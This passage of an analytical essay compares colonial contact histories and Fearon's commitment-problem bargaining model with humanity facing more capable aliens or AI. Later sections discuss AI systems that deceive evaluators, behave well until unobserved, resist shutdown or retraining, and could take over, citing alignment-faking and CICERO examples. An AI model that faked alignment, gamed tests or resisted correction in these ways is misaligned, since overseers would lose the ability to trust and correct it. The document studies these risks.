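### Why the epidemics became less deadly

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three quarters of the epidemics. In a typical epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year.

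If m is the share of a population that an epidemic kills per year, t the number of years since contact, and Y the calendar year, their fitted model is

ln m = −1.42 − 0.031t − 0.016(Y − 1963).

This gives a death rate of 24 percent for a group making contact in 1963 and 10 percent for one making contact in 2015. A single society benefits from both trends, because each year adds one to both t and Y, so its expected death rate halves about every 15 years. Epidemics also became less frequent with time since contact. But these are averages over very scattered data. Time since contact alone explains only 19 percent of the variation, and individual epidemics killed from under 1 percent to 97 percent of a population.

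A small, isolated group can't keep a disease like measles circulating, so decades may pass without a case. When the disease arrives, hardly anyone is immune. Almost everyone falls ill at once, leaving few people to find food or look after the children. Some researchers think low genetic diversity made Amazonian peoples more vulnerable. Walker and colleagues could not test this, but they took the rapid improvement as a sign that immunity and medical care mattered greatly.

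Kim Hill, one of the three, had been on site within weeks of several first contacts. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a newly contacted band of Northern Ache in Paraguay, and one person out of 25 died. The following year a missionary family contacted another Ache group and stayed with them, and none of its 35 members died from the contact. Among the Yora in Peru, missionaries provided good care for up to six months, but dozens of people died within a few weeks after they went on leave. Much the same happened at an Ache community in 1975 after a year of care. These are a few cases involving small groups, but in each the deaths depended on whether the carers stayed, and earlier care did not protect people after the carers left.

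Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between how fast populations grew after the crash and the year of contact or the distance to roads and towns. The two results are compatible because medicine could save many lives during an epidemic without changing how fast populations grew afterward.

### The societies missing from the data

Both studies suffer from survivorship bias because they judge the danger of contact only by the societies that survived it. Suppose ten groups make contact and seven die out. A researcher who counts the groups fifty years later will find only the three that recovered. The 238 societies in the census study are also survivors. If only a quarter of societies survived contact, roughly 700 others are missing from the study. The growth rate of 4 percent a year was measured only in societies that recovered, so it can't be used to estimate the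 odds of recovery.

The epidemic study has a less obvious bias. A society that dies out in its first epidemic contributes no later, milder ones, so the figures for later decades come from the hardier or luckier societies. The model allows each society its own typical death rate, which should remove some of this effect, but the data average only two epidemics per society, which limits the correction. Only the Kayapó, with 11 recorded epidemics, had enough data to track over time. Their death rates fell even faster than the general trend, but they also survived their early epidemics, so their record is subject to the same bias.

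Other cases are missing because they were poorly documented. Walker and colleagues name three missionary contacts that led to many deaths but do not appear in their data: the Zuruahã in 1978, the Zo'é in 1982 and the Ayoreo in 2008. The absence of the Ayoreo case especially weakens the optimistic reading, because the data contain only four epidemics after 2000. All four had death rates below 5 percent, and two were hepatitis, which is seldom deadly.

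### Harm that came with settlement

In what is now northern New Mexico, the population crashed long after Europeans first arrived in 1539. For *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* (2016), the anthropologist Matthew Liebmann and his colleagues mapped 18 Jemez villages with lasers and estimated the population from the size of the buildings. They dated the trees that grew up in the ruins to find out when people had left. The population fell by 87 percent, from about 6,500 to fewer than 900. Harvard Gazette's *New World devastation* (2016) reports that this happened between 1620 and 1680, after missionaries had built churches in the area.

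Trees in a ruined village show that people left, but not why. *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America* attributes the emptying of the villages to disease, conflict and the sometimes forced resettlement of Jemez people at missions. The danger grew once Europeans came to stay, though a Jemez elder in 1610, seventy years after the first of them arrived, could reasonably have concluded that the worst was over.

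The process was even slower in New Zealand. James Cook landed there in 1769. Over the next seventy years, imported diseases and wars between tribes that had acquired European muskets killed many Māori. In 1840 Māori still numbered between 90,000 and 100,000 and settlers only about 2,000, according to newzealandwars.co.nz's *Declining Māori Population*, and Māori held most of the land. That year the British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Māori land.

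The Māori and settler populations were equal by 1859, at roughly 60,000 each. The settler population had grown by almost 20 percent a year, mainly through immigration. In 1863 a law let the government confiscate land from tribes it considered rebellious. The government took more than 3.4 million acres, some of it from Māori who had fought on its side, according to NZ Herald's *The legislation behind a ‘shocking story’ of Māori land loss*. This was about 5 percent of the country. The Crown bought far more, eventually two thirds of New Zealand's land area, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*, although Māori later disputed many of the sales. By 1920 Māori held about 8 percent of the land.

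Māori tribes lost their autonomy along with their land, since a tribe without territory had little left to govern. The language lasted longer. Government village schools taught in English from 1867, but most Māori still grew up speaking Māori until around the Second World War. By the 1970s, two centuries after Cook arrived, few children did.

The Māori population reached its lowest recorded point in 1896 and then began to grow. Yet Te Ara's *Loss of Māori land* describes a boom in government purchases from 1890 to 1920, despite Māori protests. Someone looking only at the census would have thought contact was becoming less harmful while Māori were losing much of their remaining land.

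### Isolated peoples in 2025 and 2026

Some peoples still avoid contact. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). Most are in the Amazon, and the report warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. The secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples said he lacked the information to endorse that forecast but agreed that the situation was at a tipping point, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025).

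Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of uncontacted groups and mining more than 40 percent, by Survival International's count. These people can therefore lose their land before any outsider has spoken to them. *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (Heath, 2026) reports that a Peruvian government study in 2016 recommended enlarging the reserve of the Mashco Piro, who number about 750 and may be the largest uncontacted group in the world. In autumn 2026 a government commission decided to revisit the study instead of going ahead with the enlargement. ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026) reports that logging companies hold concessions in the proposed extension, and that clashes in 2024 killed at least two loggers.

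On 16 November 2026, about twenty isolated Awá approached a village in northeastern Brazil. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that they apparently asked a government team for yams and carried them back into the forest. Nobody yet knows why they came. Brazil sent health workers and repeated its policy of letting isolated peoples decide whether to have contact.

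Some anthropologists think that leaving such groups alone is a mistake. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was clearly growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizable growth. They recommend contact when a group isn't growing and a government can provide continuous medical care for years. Everyone they interviewed after contact said people stay isolated mostly because they fear extermination and slavery.

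Survival International answers that isolated peoples have chosen isolation and do well where others keep out of their forests. It quotes Wamaxuá Awá, who has lived through contact and would tell those still in the forest that there is nothing for them outside. The satellite evidence also has a gap, because people under pressure may give up gardening and live by hunting, which leaves no clearings to count. But the practical disagreement is mostly about whether any government would keep doctors in a remote forest for a decade, given that the Yora died when a much shorter commitment lapsed.

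Brazil and Peru have official agencies to protect isolated peoples, but loggers and miners still enter the forests. Vastly more intelligent newcomers might be no more united. A sincere promise from some of them to leave humans alone would protect humans only if those who made it could restrain the rest.

### How Japan caught up

Japan is the best-known case of a weaker society that caught up with stronger ones. In 1853 an American naval squadron demanded that Japan open its ports, and Japan had nothing that could stop the squadron's steam warships. Within five years Japan had signed treaties that limited its power to set tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Cholera also arrived through the ports and killed many people.

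In 1868 reformers overthrew the shogun's government in the name of Emperor Meiji. They abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, hired thousands of foreign experts, and sent much of the new leadership abroad for nearly two years to study Western institutions. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It ended the foreigners' legal privileges in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, 58 years after the warships came.

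Japan had several advantages that the Māori and the Amazonian peoples lacked. It had more than 30 million people, many of them literate, who had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries. The Western powers wanted trade and ports more than land to settle. They also competed with one another, so if Japan could not get ships or advice from one country, it could try another. One case cannot show which of these advantages were essential. China had most of them but lost wars and territory in the same decades, which suggests that the speed of political reform also mattered.

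Japan remained harsh toward weaker peoples as it caught up. During the same decades, it took over the land of the Ainu, the Indigenous people of Hokkaido, and it went on to colonize Taiwan and Korea.

Other advantages, such as schools, money and willing teachers, were useful only because people in both societies were equally intelligent. A Japanese student could learn whatever a British engineer knew and then improve on it. Residents facing a much more intelligent species might have all these advantages and still be unable to follow the lessons.

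### Two hundred years against the record

Epidemics mostly did their damage early and then faded as people gained immunity and medicine. Dispossession grew as the newcomers increased in number and wanted more land. The table compares the cases.

| Society | Start of the count | Main harm | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonian groups that survived | Sustained peaceful contact | Lowest population | 8.6 on average |
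| Jemez | Europeans reach the region, 1539 | Collapse of population, 1620–1680 | 81 to 141 |
| Māori | Cook's landing, 1769 | Loss of most North Island land, 1860s–1920 | About 90 to 150 |
| Māori | Cook's landing, 1769 | Few children speak the language, 1970s | About 200 |
| Japan | American warships arrive, 1853 | Unequal treaties, ended by 1911 | 5, recovered after 58 |

None of these societies was safe for two hundred years. The Jemez and the Māori kept their lands for long periods, but those periods ended well within the time Heilman allows.

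The newcomers in these cases could draw on large populations overseas, but Dynomight's thirty aliens have no reinforcements. Heilman also ties the danger to the newcomers' numbers, and New Zealand's history supports this. Seventy years after Cook, settlers were still about 2 percent of the population and Māori still held most of the land. The confiscations began once the settlers were as numerous as the Māori. Heilman's figure of 100,000 is extremely cautious by that standard, since 100,000 aliens among eight billion people would be as rare as a single settler in the New Zealand of 1840.

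Settlers in New Zealand went from 2 percent of the population to half in only nineteen years, at a growth rate well below the recent growth in AI chips. If AI systems had goals of their own and came to control resources as settlers did, the quiet period could be much shorter than the one the Māori had. The epidemics may have no counterpart in either the arrival or the emergence case, so the slow harm is the more relevant part of the record. Residents also have less warning of slow harm, because land sales and English lessons do not look catastrophic at the time.

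### Objections to the colonial analogy

In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a large search for signals from other civilizations, asked four scholars of Indigenous studies what its scientists should know about making contact. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) objected to the assumption that some civilizations are "advanced" and others are not. Europeans used that ranking to justify conquest, and it still shapes how people imagine aliens. A society that excels at long-range signaling need not excel at anything else, and a culture's intelligence can't be measured the way a person's can.

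William Lempert, an anthropologist in the group, added that Western science fiction nearly always imagines aliens as violent settlers or raiders. He considers this a projection by people whose own societies colonized others and who assume that strangers would do the same. If he is right, colonial history shows what certain human societies did under particular political and economic pressures, and is weak evidence of what a different kind of being would want.

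The group used that history to warn scientists about their own conduct, since humans might be the ones who do the harm. Sonya Atalay wrote that good intentions can be disastrous without careful attention to their effects. Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (2023), by members of the group, gives Cook as an example. The Royal Society sent him to observe Venus from Tahiti and forbade any colonial activity, but the Crown also ordered him to map and claim territory on the way home. The scientific instructions were sincere but made no difference to what followed in Australia and New Zealand.

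Kim TallBear, another member, recalled that some of the astronomers were dismissive of this advice and talked among themselves during the presentation, according to Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022).

The objection to ranking whole civilizations is sound, so the conquests cannot be used as evidence about intelligence. The objection is weaker against the idea of a capability gap, which implies nothing about the worth of either side. Lempert's point about projection also applies more strongly to motives than to timing. Newcomers who never wanted land or labor would not repeat New Zealand's history, but any who wanted something humans have might become more harmful as their numbers grew, whatever their culture.

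David Shorter, the fourth member, suggested treating contact as a long phase that includes watching and listening before anyone meets, instead of an event on a given day. This makes a claim like "two hundred safe years" harder to test, because the answer depends on when the count begins. The Jemez had eight decades before the collapse if the count begins with the first Europeans in the region, but almost none if it begins with the missions.

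## Whether early good conduct predicts later conduct

The Spanish kept their treaties with their native allies only while they needed help against the Aztecs. Newcomers who are at first few and dependent on the residents would have a similar reason to behave well, so decades of friendly relations might be poor evidence of how they will behave later.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to find one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its greater strength later.

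This can happen even if nobody lies. In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and both would like to avoid a war. The growing side may sincerely offer generous terms, but no court can enforce them, and once it is stronger it can get better terms by demanding them. The declining side expects this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. According to Fearon, the prospect of a worse settlement can be reason enough to fight, even if the declining side doesn't expect an attack.

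In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that Germany's fear of Russia's growing army caused the First World War by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk war.

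### When the declining side does better to fight

Suppose two sides share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period, such as a year's output from disputed land. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each side puts on the next period compared with the present one. The whole stream is then worth

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

Multiplying every value by 1 − d makes the weights of all periods sum to 1. The present period then has a weight of 1 − d, and all later periods together have a weight of d.

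The declining side would win a war now with probability p1, and a war in any later period with the lower probability p2. The winner takes the whole stream. Fighting costs the declining side c and the growing side k, both measured as shares of the stream. A war now is therefore worth p1 − c to the declining side.

If it waits, the most it can get in the present period is everything, which is worth 1 − d. From the next period on, the growing side could expect 1 − p2 − k from a war, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most p2 + k for the declining side, which therefore prefers conflict now if

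p1 − c > (1 − d) + d(p2 + k).

The right-hand side is the best peace that the growing side can credibly offer.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition. The declining side fights if

D > 1 + d × (1/(1 − d) − R),

where D is what it can secure by force now and R is what the growing side will be able to secure by force in the next period. Multiplying by 1 − d, and writing p1 − c for (1 − d)D and 1 − p2 − k for (1 − d)R, gives the condition above. Powell measures the cost of war as a share s of the stream that fighting destroys, which makes c equal to s × p1 and k equal to s × (1 − p2). When both sides are very patient, so that d is close to 1, the condition becomes (p1 − p2)(1 − s) > s, which is Powell's own result.

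In Fearon's version, the growing side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, so the declining side can expect only p2 − c later. A smaller shift in power is therefore enough to give the declining side reason to fight.

If p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.05, c = k = 0.1 and d = 0.95, fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining side. The best credible peace is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 0.19, so the declining side fights.

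### Smaller and slower shifts

With the other numbers unchanged, peace is possible if p2 is at least 0.37, meaning that the declining side's chance of winning falls by no more than about 23 percentage points.

Spreading a large fall over time also helps. If it takes n periods, the declining side could at best keep everything for n periods and p2 + k after that, which is worth

(1 − dⁿ) + dⁿ(p2 + k).

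| Fall in the declining side's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.05 in one period | 0.50 | 0.19 | Conflict |
| 0.60 to 0.40 in one period | 0.50 | 0.53 | Peace possible |
| 0.60 to 0.05 in five equal steps | 0.50 | 0.34 | Conflict |
| 0.60 to 0.05 in eleven equal steps | 0.50 | 0.52 | Peace possible |

Each of the five steps in the third row is small enough to tolerate alone, but the declining side looks ahead to where they lead. The fall also has to be gradual, because if power held steady for ten periods and then collapsed, the declining side would face the choice in the first row just before the collapse.

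In the last row, the growing side makes peace worth keeping by letting the other side have everything for eleven periods, and then takes 85 percent. It would look perfectly generous to anyone who watched the first ten periods, but it acts out of pure self-interest. Waiting is worth 0.48 to it, while a war at the start is worth only 0.30.

### Newcomers who are few and helpful at first

Thirty newly landed aliens would almost certainly lose a war against humans. Suppose that humans have a 99 percent chance of winning and that fighting would destroy 1 percent of what is at stake, so that fighting is worth 0.98 to them. Suppose also that the humans' chance of winning then falls at a steady rate to 5 percent over Heilman's two hundred years, and that k is still 0.1.

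The result depends heavily on how much people care about their descendants. If each year counts for 5 percent less than the year before, the best credible peace is worth about 0.99, and humans should leave the aliens alone. If each year counts for only 0.1 percent less, it is worth about 0.30, and by this reasoning humans should attack the thirty aliens on arrival, even though the aliens are helpful.

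The formula gives this ugly answer partly because it puts no value on the newcomers' lives or contributions and assumes that they will take whatever they can get. These simplifications matter less if power shifts quickly. If the same fall took five years, fighting would be better for the residents than the best credible peace at either discount rate, and they would need some other reason to trust the newcomers.

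In the emergence case, people could act early without a war by declining to build a more capable AI, or by switching one off before they depend on it. Either would require far less sacrifice than a war. But the formula treats humanity as a single player, while in practice the companies that would have to hold back are the ones that profit from going ahead.

Newcomers who wanted peace could help by limiting their own strength. Fearon notes that a growing state can gain from limiting itself because it may avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that won territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Newcomers could accept a cap on their numbers, or leave the residents in control of the power stations. In the main example, they would have to leave the residents at least a 37 percent chance of winning a war.

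The expense of permanent vigilance can itself be a reason for war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Powell shows that even without a shift in power, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides must spend on defense each period. Residents who had to guard against well-behaved newcomers forever might also come to prefer war.

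### Shared values, dependence and waiting

Newcomers who shared the residents' values would keep treating them well even after it became safe to stop. Shared values are the most reassuring explanation of good conduct, although the universalists described earlier, who value life in general, might still replace humans.

A superintelligence could also treat humans well because it depends on them, without any goodwill. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If humans could flee to a rival AI, competition would restrain it. If it ruled alone, it would have a stake in everything humans produce, and would behave like a rational autocrat who avoids ruining the people he taxes. This restraint lasts only while human output is worth having, and life under such a ruler could still be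 miserable.

Newcomers might also behave well because they already want something the residents would never accept and would fail if they acted too soon. Newcomers who were waiting could turn on everyone at once, whereas those who depended on the residents would probably become less considerate gradually, starting with the people they no longer needed.

Some kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

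| Evidence | Shared values | Dependence | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they treat residents they no longer need | Stays good | Gets worse | Stays good while others are watching |
| What they do when sure that nobody is watching | Stays good | Gets worse where they need nothing | Gets worse where it helps their plans |
| Whether they permanently give up power | They may accept | They may accept, to keep what they need | They refuse, or look for a way around it |

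Ordinary good behavior can't separate shared values from waiting, because both predict it. Let V stand for shared values, W for waiting and G for a year of good conduct. By Bayes' rule, each such year multiplies the odds of V against W by

P(G | V) / P(G | W).

Residents can learn much more about newcomers' values from effective tests than from good conduct alone. Suppose newcomers who share the residents' values always behave well, while those who don't are waiting to act and slip up in 1 percent of years. Ten years of good conduct would then raise the odds of shared values by only about 11 percent. If tests could expose the waiting newcomers in 20 percent of years, ten years of passed tests would multiply those odds by about nine.

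How sure the residents need to be that the newcomers share their values depends on the commitment problem. Let v be the probability that they do, in which case the residents lose nothing (a value of 1), and let w be the value of the best credible peace with newcomers who don't. Waiting is worth at most v + (1 − v)w. In the main example, v has to be at least 38 percent for peace to be better than fighting. In the example of thirty aliens facing a patient humanity, v has to be at least about 97 percent.

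### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that three causes of war between states would be unusually strong between humans and AI with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

The first is disagreement about who would win. If each side expects to win, no settlement will satisfy both. It is hard to measure what AI systems can do, there has never been a war of this kind, and many humans may assume that AIs will always be docile. Either side might also bluff. Fearon gives an example from before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when Japanese leaders knew that their army was better than Russia believed but could not prove it without revealing how they planned to fight.

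Goldstein's second cause is shifts in power. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help to build their successors. Sudden jumps worry him most, because rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining when power shifts gradually. He also points out that some compromises would shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so neither side can easily give way.

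The third cause would make a war worse once it had begun. Human enemies sometimes limit their wars by observing obvious lines, such as stopping at a coast or not using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points, because each side expects the other to recognize them without discussion. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so "spare our cities and we will spare yours" would offer it nothing.

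Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, designing AIs that analyze information similarly to humans, and perhaps giving them territory or a role in democratic politics. A cap deals most directly with the commitment problem, but somebody has to enforce it. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is that if ants worked out how they might negotiate with humans, they would have solved only a small part of their survival problem. Goldstein accepts that his model does not apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. It covers the years before that, when bargaining could still make a difference.

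### Legal rights as a peace arrangement

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal does not depend on whether AIs are conscious, because its purpose is to protect humans.

Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth less to the owner than a replacement with an overlap of 80 percent, so the owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI then has good reason to resist, and the government would side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game in which each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Each cell gives the humans' payoff first:

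| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment do not help, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off does little either, because the AI would know that humans would gain by revoking it later.

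Contracts could help because both parties gain from each one. For example, humans might offer computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since the destroyed side could not sue. But many small exchanges could make continued peace worth more than a victory that ends trade.

The commitment formula gives a rough idea of how large the gains would have to be. If trade makes the total G times as large as what either side could seize, the best credible peace is worth

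G − d(1 − p2 − k)

to the residents. In the main example, G must be at least 1.31, so trade has to add about 31 percent. Even that assumes the residents get all of the gain.

Trade doesn't guarantee peace in Salib and Goldstein's model, because attacking is still each side's best response if it expects the other to attack. They argue that granting rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate, and that a record of small deals would build trust. But an AI that was waiting for a better time to attack would also keep its contracts.

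The proposal could also backfire. An AI might use its rights to grow rich, spend the money on becoming more powerful, and attack once it had nothing left to fear or gain from humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. They would also bar AIs from buying weapons or political influence. These rules work only while humans can detect and punish violations, which is least likely when AIs are strongest.

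Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would at worst delay a conflict that was coming anyway. This depends on the payoffs in their table, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. Fearon gives a reason to doubt that striking first is usually so attractive. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantages of attacking first, yet they had earlier lived at peace with the same military technology. If humans and AIs could coexist for a while without AI rights, making AIs richer by granting them rights might create a danger instead of postponing one.

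AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, also covers practical objections: whether companies could make money from AIs with rights, which AIs would qualify, and how to tell one AI from another. The last problem matters because a million copies with the same goals might hold a million contracts and still act as a single agent.

### Residents who design the newcomers

If residents in the emergence case managed to give the newcomers shared values from the start, the newcomers would not want to exploit their later strength, and the commitment problem would largely disappear.

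In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that newcomers would be safe or very useful even if they were obedient. He imagines that ants had somehow designed humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and he assumes that these humans would obey. He tells the story through the memoirs of seven of them.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They are entirely loyal, but when a disease kills the ants they have no idea what to do, because the ants never had the concept of studying disease. In the second, humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill.

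Conitzer then tries various restrictions on the humans. Humans who may only give advice can tell ants where food is but cannot explain an infection. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognize can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. Other humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, while the ants remain on Earth. In the last memoir, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics and decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light.

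The loyal bridge builders show that good conduct can be a poor predictor of later conduct even when nobody is dependent or waiting. They behaved well in every situation the ants had foreseen but failed in one the ants could not have imagined. The anteater farmers would have passed any test an ant could devise.

The analogy assumes a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants. Conitzer notes that many researchers have more modest AI in mind, and that people may understand much of what a superior mind explains, given enough time and help. Unlike ants, people can ask questions and demand a second opinion. He also allows that some of the restricted arrangements might be good enough, even if they waste many opportunities.

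### Models that suspect a test

Designers can also test an AI before relying on it, and can repeat a test thousands of times. These tests are informative only if an AI that plans to behave badly later would sometimes fail them. That is harder to assume when some recent models say they suspect they are being tested, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

If a model suspects it is being tested, good results are weaker evidence of good values. In the earlier calculation, such suspicion could reduce the share of waiting newcomers that a test exposes each year from 20 percent to 1 percent. The suspicion is not evidence of bad intentions, because a model with good values could notice a test as easily as one with bad values.

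Earlier AI systems give reason to worry that early good conduct may not last. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude. The model reasoned that it should pretend to share its developers' goals until it had passed its evaluations. They also cite CICERO, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy and has persuaded human players to form alliances that it later broke. Neither case shows that such behavior arises by itself in ordinary use, since Anthropic trained the first model to have a hidden goal and betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy.

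Researchers could avoid the problem by using interpretability tools to examine a model's internal workings instead of its conduct. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists these tools among the ways AIs might one day make their commitments verifiable. If the side gaining power could prove what it would do later, that would solve Fearon's problem. However, Goldstein counts the present difficulty of interpreting AI systems among the causes of a possible war.

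An AI's suspicion that it is being tested could protect humans for a time. If an AI were waiting for a safe chance to misbehave but could never tell a test from real use, it would have to behave well in both. This protection depends on how well the AI can tell them apart, and a more intelligent AI will probably be better at it.

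## What humans would gain, and for how long

As long as the newcomers behave well, for whatever reason, people can benefit from living beside them. The newcomers could sell things that nobody on Earth knows how to make and answer questions that human scientists have been unable to resolve. Some economists expect people to remain useful trading partners however large the gap in ability becomes. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

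### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose that in one day a newcomer can produce either 100 machine designs or 20 baskets of food, while a human can produce either 1 design or 4 baskets. The newcomer is a hundred times better at designing and five times better at farming. But for every basket it grows, the newcomer gives up 5 designs that it could have made in the same time, and the human gives up only a quarter of a design. Both gain if the human sells food at any price between a quarter of a design and 5 designs a basket. At a price of 1 design, the result is as follows:

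| | Without trade | With trade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the human gets for a day's work | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Designs the newcomer gives up to get 4 baskets | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this reasoning to radiology. The computing power an AI would use on one complicated case could diagnose thousands of other scans, so a hospital does better to leave that case to the radiologist. But the principle does not determine how the two sides divide the gain. At an exchange rate of 0.3 designs per basket, the human in the example would end the day with 1.2 designs, hardly more than by working alone.

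The example also leaves out the time the newcomer spends dealing with humans. The human's 4 baskets save the newcomer a fifth of a day. If it needs longer than that to explain the order, check the food and correct mistakes, it should grow the food itself. The same 4 baskets would save only about half an hour for a newcomer that could grow 200 a day, so newcomers need human work less as they improve.

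Humans also need land and energy to stay alive. If the land that feeds one person could instead power machines that produce 30 designs a day, newcomers would pay up to 30 designs a day for it. The person's farm work is worth at most 20 designs a day, so a tenant farmer would be outbid and lose the land. An owner could rent it out and live better than before, as long as someone was still selling food.

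Newcomers might also gain more by taking than by trading. *comparative advantage and ai*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that the theorem assumes each side can choose to be left alone. The theorem shows that trade is better than isolation, but robbery might be better than both. In the example, seizing the land would bring the newcomer 30 designs a day and trade brings it 16, so seizure is better for the newcomer if it uses up fewer than 14 designs a day. The same discussion calls the claim that European colonists hardly traded with Native Americans "wildly mistaken". Trade did not prevent dispossession there or in New Zealand.

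### Ants and bees

Grace (2023) thinks that ants could do work worth buying, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, looking for leaks inside walls, or leaving people's houses when asked. She is answering people who doubt that AI would trade with humans. They often say that humans don't trade with ants, usually meaning that ants have nothing worth buying. By her estimate, a colony of meat ants can carry 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3, and she supposes they would work for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

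In Grace's view, humans don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell an ant what the job is or what it would get in return, and the ant might not remember the agreement five minutes later. AI can already talk to people, so this obstacle does not apply. Humans also wouldn't have to understand an AI's most difficult ideas to trade with it. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off.

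Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything humans can. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. The one service humans could always offer is getting out of the way, but this would only save newcomers the effort of removing humans by force, which might be very small.

*what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic. It describes bee scholars in 10,000 BC who worry that humans will one day be powerful enough to destroy them. The danger is real, but the bees overestimate it because they don't understand pollination. Once humans understand it, they have a selfish reason to keep bees alive. Similarly, an AI might enlist people to search for a rare orchid instead of building robots, or spare people in case they become useful later.

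According to the essay, powerful species mostly avoid or ignore weaker ones, as humans do with jellyfish and plankton. Greater capability makes it easier to destroy another species, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. By this argument, there is no reason to expect a more capable AI to choose destruction more often than other powerful species have.

That argument leaves out a third effect, which is that greater capability makes the weaker party easier to replace. Bees are safe as pollinators because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate an orchard. Jellyfish are poor evidence too, since they don't live on land that people want to farm. The essay mentions rainforest species that humans have harmed through indifference. Even useful bees live under human control, since beekeepers take their honey, choose which queens breed, and kill sick hives.

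### What happened to working horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with horses, which had been useful until machines replaced them. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes a later account of the comparison by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railroads replaced the stagecoach. Those sixty years alone would have suggested that technology was good for horses.

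Then engines became able to do nearly everything horses did. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. By then, the remaining animals mainly pulled light equipment such as planters, according to Csorba's government report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*.

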